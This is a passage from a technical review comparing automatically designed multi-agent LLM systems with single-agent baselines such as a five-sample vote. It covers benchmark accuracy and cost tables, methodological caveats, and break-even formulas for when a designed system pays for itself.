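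Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so that average doesn't represent the whole field. Results also depend on who runs the tests. MAS-Orchestra scored 8.9 points above the baselines in its developers' tests but 2.4 points below them in a later audit.

A search can also produce a false gain because its winning design may have scored best by luck. In a simulated search over 20 designs with no real advantage, a comparison that did not account for the search showed a gain 24.6 percent of the time. A nested test, which separates choosing a design from evaluating it, lowered this to 2.0 percent.

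### Six generated systems against a vote over five answers

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared CoT-SC with five samples against systems generated by ADAS (Meta Agent Search), AFlow, MaAS, MAS-Orchestra, DyLAN and MAS-Zero. For each question, MAS-Zero tries chain of thought, CoT-SC, debate and a form of self-refine, then five rounds of new designs. A verifier then picks one of the answers.

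The executors were GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA with reliable answers), HLE-Maths (graduate-level maths from Humanity's Last Exam), SWE-bench Lite and BrowseComp-Plus, with 166 to 268 test questions each. These are the results for GPT-5, in percent, with the total cost in brackets:

| System | GPQA-Diamond | HLE-Maths | SWE-bench Lite | BrowseComp-Plus |
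|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 87.1 ($7) | 29.9 ($34) | 43.9 ($15) | 83.3 ($13) |
| CoT-SC | 87.4 ($46) | 33.9 ($116) | 57.1 ($286) | 83.9 ($67) |
| DyLAN | 82.3 ($38) | 35.5 ($115) | 56.0 ($227) | 76.2 ($46) |
| MAS-Zero | 86.8 ($637) | 38.2 ($1,288) | 45.5 ($998) | 71.6 ($1,370) |
| ADAS | 85.2 ($832) | 34.6 ($847) | 27.2 ($125) | 67.6 ($650) |
| AFlow | 84.1 ($275) | 32.7 ($785) | 39.1 ($998) | 75.8 ($190) |
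| MaAS | 87.0 ($39) | 35.3 ($221) | 32.7 ($95) | 81.6 ($126) |
| MAS-Orchestra | 85.5 ($42) | 37.6 ($147) | 41.8 ($84) | 77.9 ($87) |

The vote scores higher in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and all five exceptions are on HLE-Maths. There, MAS-Zero solves about seven more of the 168 problems than the vote, at eleven times the cost. MAS-Orchestra solves six more than the vote for 27 percent more money. The standard error of one score is about six problems, so neither lead is secure. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DyLAN solved 32.1 percent of HLE-Maths and the vote 26.2 percent, in a single run. With GPT-4o, no method reached 5 percent. Jwalapuram and colleagues conclude that a complex design can help only when the underlying model is already strong enough for the task.

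Their summary, that the vote consistently wins while generated systems cost up to ten times as much, overstates both points. On GPQA-Diamond with GPT-OSS-120B, DyLAN scored 75.7 percent for $0.90 and the vote scored 71.5 percent for $1.90. With GPT-5, DyLAN was cheaper than the vote on all four benchmarks, while MAS-Zero cost between 3 and 21 times as much as the vote. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of system. One GPT-5 call per bug fixed 43.9 percent of the SWE-bench bugs, while no GPT-4o system fixed more than 22 percent.

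Some details of the set-up favour the single agent. For chain of thought and CoT-SC, Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best scores they observed across the different methods' set-ups. If six measurements of one baseline have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will on average be about 2.5 points above the mean. That could explain the small gaps on GPQA-Diamond, but not the large ones on SWE-bench or BrowseComp-Plus. The CoT-SC vote on SWE-bench also cost 19 times as much as a single call, although five samples should cost about five times as much, so it may have involved more than sampling.

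Each search also used only 32 validation questions, so every score had a standard error of up to 9 points. To save money, Jwalapuram and colleagues cut ADAS from 30 rounds to 15 on HLE-Maths, 10 on BrowseComp-Plus and 5 on SWE-bench when GPT-5 was the executor.

BrowseComp-Plus seems to have been easier in Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests than in MAS-Orchestra's. A single chain of thought with GPT-OSS-120B scored 68.7 percent in their tests, while the same model scored 1.1 percent in MAS-Orchestra's. Jwalapuram and colleagues probably put the relevant documents in the prompt, which would make this a reading test with no search for a team of agents to divide up.

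### A task designed for teams

These benchmarks may not suit multi-agent systems. To test this, Jwalapuram and colleagues built a synthetic financial task with 588 test problems and 16 validation problems. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and the trades of two to six investors. The investors share one unfinished trade, and the question is who could have reached a profit target first or last.

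In one example, Michael has spent $62,318.78 on earlier trades and made $540.14. He has sold 69 Nvidia shares at $184.84, and his target is a 1 percent profit on everything he spends, including the Nvidia shares. The most he can have paid per share is:

(540.14 + 69 × 184.84 − 623.19) / (69 × 1.01) = $181.82

Nvidia first traded at or below that price on 20 January. It reached George's limit of $189.67 on 29 December and never reached Kevin's limit of $165.97, so George wins. The arithmetic is easy to get wrong. For example, an agent that forgot to count the Nvidia shares as spending would get $183.64 for Michael.

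Each investor's calculation is independent, so a team of agents can do them in parallel. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote such a team by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets, a second finds excerpts with the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations using only those excerpts. A Python program runs this chain for every investor and compares the dates.

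| Executor | CoT-SC | DyLAN | Hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% ($170) | 18.9% ($514) | 22.6% ($245) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% ($15) | 32.7% ($73) | 36.1% ($5) |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% ($478) | 61.3% ($1,190) | 96.5% ($555) |

The only other generated system that clearly beat the vote was MAS-Orchestra, which reached 63.0 percent with GPT-5 for $910. ADAS scored 20.2 percent with GPT-5, less than half the score of a single chain of thought.

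Most of the methods could not have produced the winning design. The ready-made parts of MaAS and the sub-agents of MAS-Orchestra each attempt the whole problem, and Jwalapuram and colleagues ran MAS-Orchestra in a mode that chooses only one sub-agent. AFlow had operators for answering and for choosing among answers, but not the one that runs code. ADAS writes arbitrary Python code, so it could have produced the winning design, but it had only ten rounds with GPT-5. The 16 validation problems were also too few to separate designs that differ by 10 points.

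The hand-designed team had a large advantage because the people who wrote it had also written the problem generator, so they knew every step of the solution. The team's program also did the last comparison in Python, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists this 40-point gap among gains that come with unequal tools. A single agent with the same list of steps and a Python tool would be a fairer comparison. Keeping each agent's context short probably mattered little, since the average prompt is only about 4,300 tokens. The result is therefore strong evidence that a good task-specific template helps, and weaker evidence that using several agents does.

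### What the generated designs contained

Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the components of the generated systems and found that many of the roles were redundant. In DyLAN, the agents agreed unanimously from the start in about 70 percent of cases with GPT-4o and over 90 percent with GPT-5. Replacing the expert roles with identical assistants gave 54.4 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 53.4 percent for the experts.

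MAS-Zero's later rounds added little. Its verifier picked a design from the five search rounds less than 15 percent of the time, and GPT-4o picked the first answer on the list in over 45 percent of cases. Jwalapuram and colleagues call this a bias towards early positions. But the first answer always came from plain chain of thought, so the verifier may have picked it for its content rather than its position. Shuffling the list would show which explanation is right. If the answers agreed, the choice didn't affect the result, but the user still paid for all of them.

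Several searches produced designs close to CoT-SC. Of 14 final AFlow workflows, seven ran one prompt three times and chose among the results, and four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote. The workflows resemble CoT-SC partly because AFlow's operators allowed few other designs. On GPQA-Diamond, ADAS designs that included self-consistency averaged 82.2 percent, 1.3 points above the average for all its designs, while more specialised ways of coordinating agents made almost no difference.

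The accuracy of ADAS designs usually peaked early and then fell. It had seemed to climb steadily in the original ARC experiment, but the winning design was the one with the highest test score, as the ADAS developers confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues.

The systems that choose a design for each question adapted little. MAS-Orchestra never chose CoT-SC and almost never chose plain chain of thought on any of the five tasks. It used debate or self-refine for nearly every question, even though CoT-SC beat it on most benchmarks. Debate's share ranged from 29 percent on the financial task to 85 percent on GPQA-Diamond, so Jwalapuram and colleagues are not quite right to describe this as the same policy everywhere. But MAS-Orchestra used debate more on GPQA-Diamond than on the much harder HLE-Maths, so it was not matching effort to difficulty.

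MaAS shows how a strong executor can weaken the training signal, since workflows that all answer correctly differ only in cost. On BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5, 74 percent of the operators the controller chose were direct calls. This was a sensible choice, because a single call scored within a point of the vote at a fifth of the price.

### ST-Bench and the case for generated systems

In *ST-Bench*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with GPT-5. Their benchmark has 100 data-analysis tasks, of which 89 concern rivers, crops or methane from wetlands and the rest are general controls. In one task, the system receives weather and streamflow records for ten river basins and must train three prediction models, compare them and report how well they did. The system has to read the files, write the analysis and run it.

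A result is usable only if it contains finite numbers, at least one positive, and no −1 placeholder. A task's score is the share of queries with a usable result multiplied by the average share of targets those results meet. A system that returns usable results on two of five queries, and meets half the targets on those two, scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The maximum score over the benchmark is 100.

Cheng and colleagues tested AFlow, GPTSwarm, MetaAgent, W4S and AutoAgents. They trained each method once per task and once per category of task, which makes ten configurations. Their cheapest baseline, one attempt by GPT-5, scored 11.0:

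| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| GPTSwarm, per category | 32.0 |
| GPTSwarm, per task | 30.3 |
| W4S, per task | 29.4 |
| AFlow, per task | 26.6 |
| W4S, per category | 26.0 |
| One attempt by GPT-5 | 11.0 |
| AutoAgents, per category | 8.2 |

Nine of the ten beat the single attempt, and the tenth lost mainly because Cheng and colleagues let it answer only five test queries per category. GPTSwarm's best configuration took about 4.5 times as long per query as the single attempt. W4S took 1.85 times as long and got most of the benefit, so it would be the better choice for most users.

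The generated systems won by producing a usable result more often. When they produced one, they typically met 50 to 58 percent of the targets, about the same as the single agent. The training reward may have contributed to this similarity. Half of it was the share of the single agent's earlier value that a system reached, capped at 100 percent, so a system gained nothing on that half by doing better than the single agent.

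Long searches don't explain much of the gains. AFlow had two rounds, W4S had three proposals, and MetaAgent wrote one design with no search. A workflow that separates loading the data from analysing it, or that retries after a crash, may be enough to produce the gains. Even GPTSwarm, which had the highest win rate of any configuration, beat the single attempt on only about half of the tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree

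The most obvious difference is the baseline, which was five attempts and a vote for Jwalapuram and colleagues and one attempt for Cheng and colleagues. A program can check whether a result is usable without knowing the right answer, by looking for missing numbers and placeholders, so a single agent could try again whenever its output failed that check. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 59 percent of the time, and the four would take about as long as GPTSwarm. Real failures on the same files would often repeat, so the gain would be smaller, but a baseline with retries might still close much of the gap.

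The choice of baseline can't fully explain why results differ. AFlow with GPT-5 scored below a single chain of thought on three of Jwalapuram and colleagues' four main benchmarks, but more than doubled the score of a single attempt in ST-Bench. The tasks also matter. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5 nearly always returns an answer, and the difficulty is knowing the science. On the Earth-science tasks, a single mistake in reading a file can leave the agent with nothing to report, so extra steps that catch errors can help more.

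The scoring rule magnifies this difference. A system that returns usable results on 40 percent of queries scores twice as high as one that does so on 20 percent, even if its scientific reasoning is no better. That is reasonable for a user who needs some analysis of the data, but GPTSwarm's tripled score does not show a threefold improvement in scientific reasoning.

The studies also count costs differently. Jwalapuram and colleagues include the cost of searching for the design, which makes a reusable system look expensive because that cost is spread over only 166 test questions. Cheng and colleagues measure only the time needed to answer a query.

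Other studies have found generated systems that beat stronger baselines. *MAS-Loop* (Lin, Yang and Qin, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write a system for each question, and another to read a record of the run, repair one fault and run the system again. The resulting systems averaged 43.4 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 30.4 for CoT-SC, and beat it on all seven. On AIME the scores were 47.4 and 26.3 percent. Five of six earlier automatic methods scored below CoT-SC on average, including AFlow (25.5) and MAS-Orchestra (24.2). The comparison doesn't include cost, and a repaired system has to run twice, so CoT-SC might score higher if it had the same budget, though the 21-point gap on AIME would be hard to close that way.

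The EvoMAS experiments did match the budget. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, EvoMAS fixed 42.7 percent of the bugs using 29 million tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran a single agent ten times and had the model that judges EvoMAS's designs choose the best attempt. This took 40 million tokens and fixed 37.8 percent. When a single agent kept working until it had used 29 million tokens, it fixed 33.6 percent, the same share as with 2.3 million. EvoMAS's lead over the ten attempts is only about one and a half standard errors if the two scores are independent, but extra attempts clearly help only so much on this task.

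The gap is much larger on some tasks. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a navigation puzzle on which the workflows from one AFlow search averaged 0.89, while the single model scored at most 0.15. The paper presents this puzzle as a case with a large gap, so the result doesn't show how large the gap typically is.

### When a design pays for itself

Even an accurate system may not be worth its price. El and colleagues treat the total cost of a designed system as a one-off design cost plus a cost for every query, and ask when it gives a cheaper right answer than a hand-made agent. Let C₀ be the design cost, a the accuracy and c the cost per query, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the designed system. After n queries, the cost per right answer is (C₀ + n·c₁) / (n·a₁) for the designed system and c₀ / a₀ for the baseline. Setting the two equal gives the break-even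 point:

n = C₀ / (a₁·c₀ / a₀ − c₁)

Suppose a search costs $300 and raises accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, and both systems cost $0.02 per query. The search pays for itself after n = 300 / (0.0267 − 0.02) = 45,000 queries. If the designed system costs $0.03 per query, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself. In general, a system that is a third more accurate must cost less than a third more to run, however many queries it handles.

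El and colleagues found that the designed agents broke even after about 15,000 queries on DROP and MMLU when Meta Agent Search showed the meta agent only the seed agents. This version had done no worse on average than showing it the whole archive. On MGSM and GPQA, and with the other versions of the search, the designed agents never broke even, because they cost more per query than the seed agents and their gains in accuracy were too small to make up for it.

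The break-even point depends heavily on the cost of the search. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*, testing designs cost about $2.56 per search, not counting the meta agent's calls, because the puzzles were short and there were only 20 validation examples. At that cost, the example above would break even after about 380 queries instead of 45,000.

Cost per right answer is also a narrow measure. On HLE-Maths with GPT-5, a single chain of thought costs about a third as much per right answer as the vote, which costs slightly less than MAS-Orchestra. By this measure alone, there would be no reason to vote. The measure suits work where a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again cheaply, and El and colleagues say their analysis fits fields where answers can be checked reliably.

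Where checking is hard, each additional right answer has its own value, v. The designed system then pays for itself after n = C₀ / ((a₁ − a₀)·v − (c₁ − c₀)) queries. At v = $1, the system that costs $0.03 per query pays for itself after about 1,600 queries, though it never did under the first rule.
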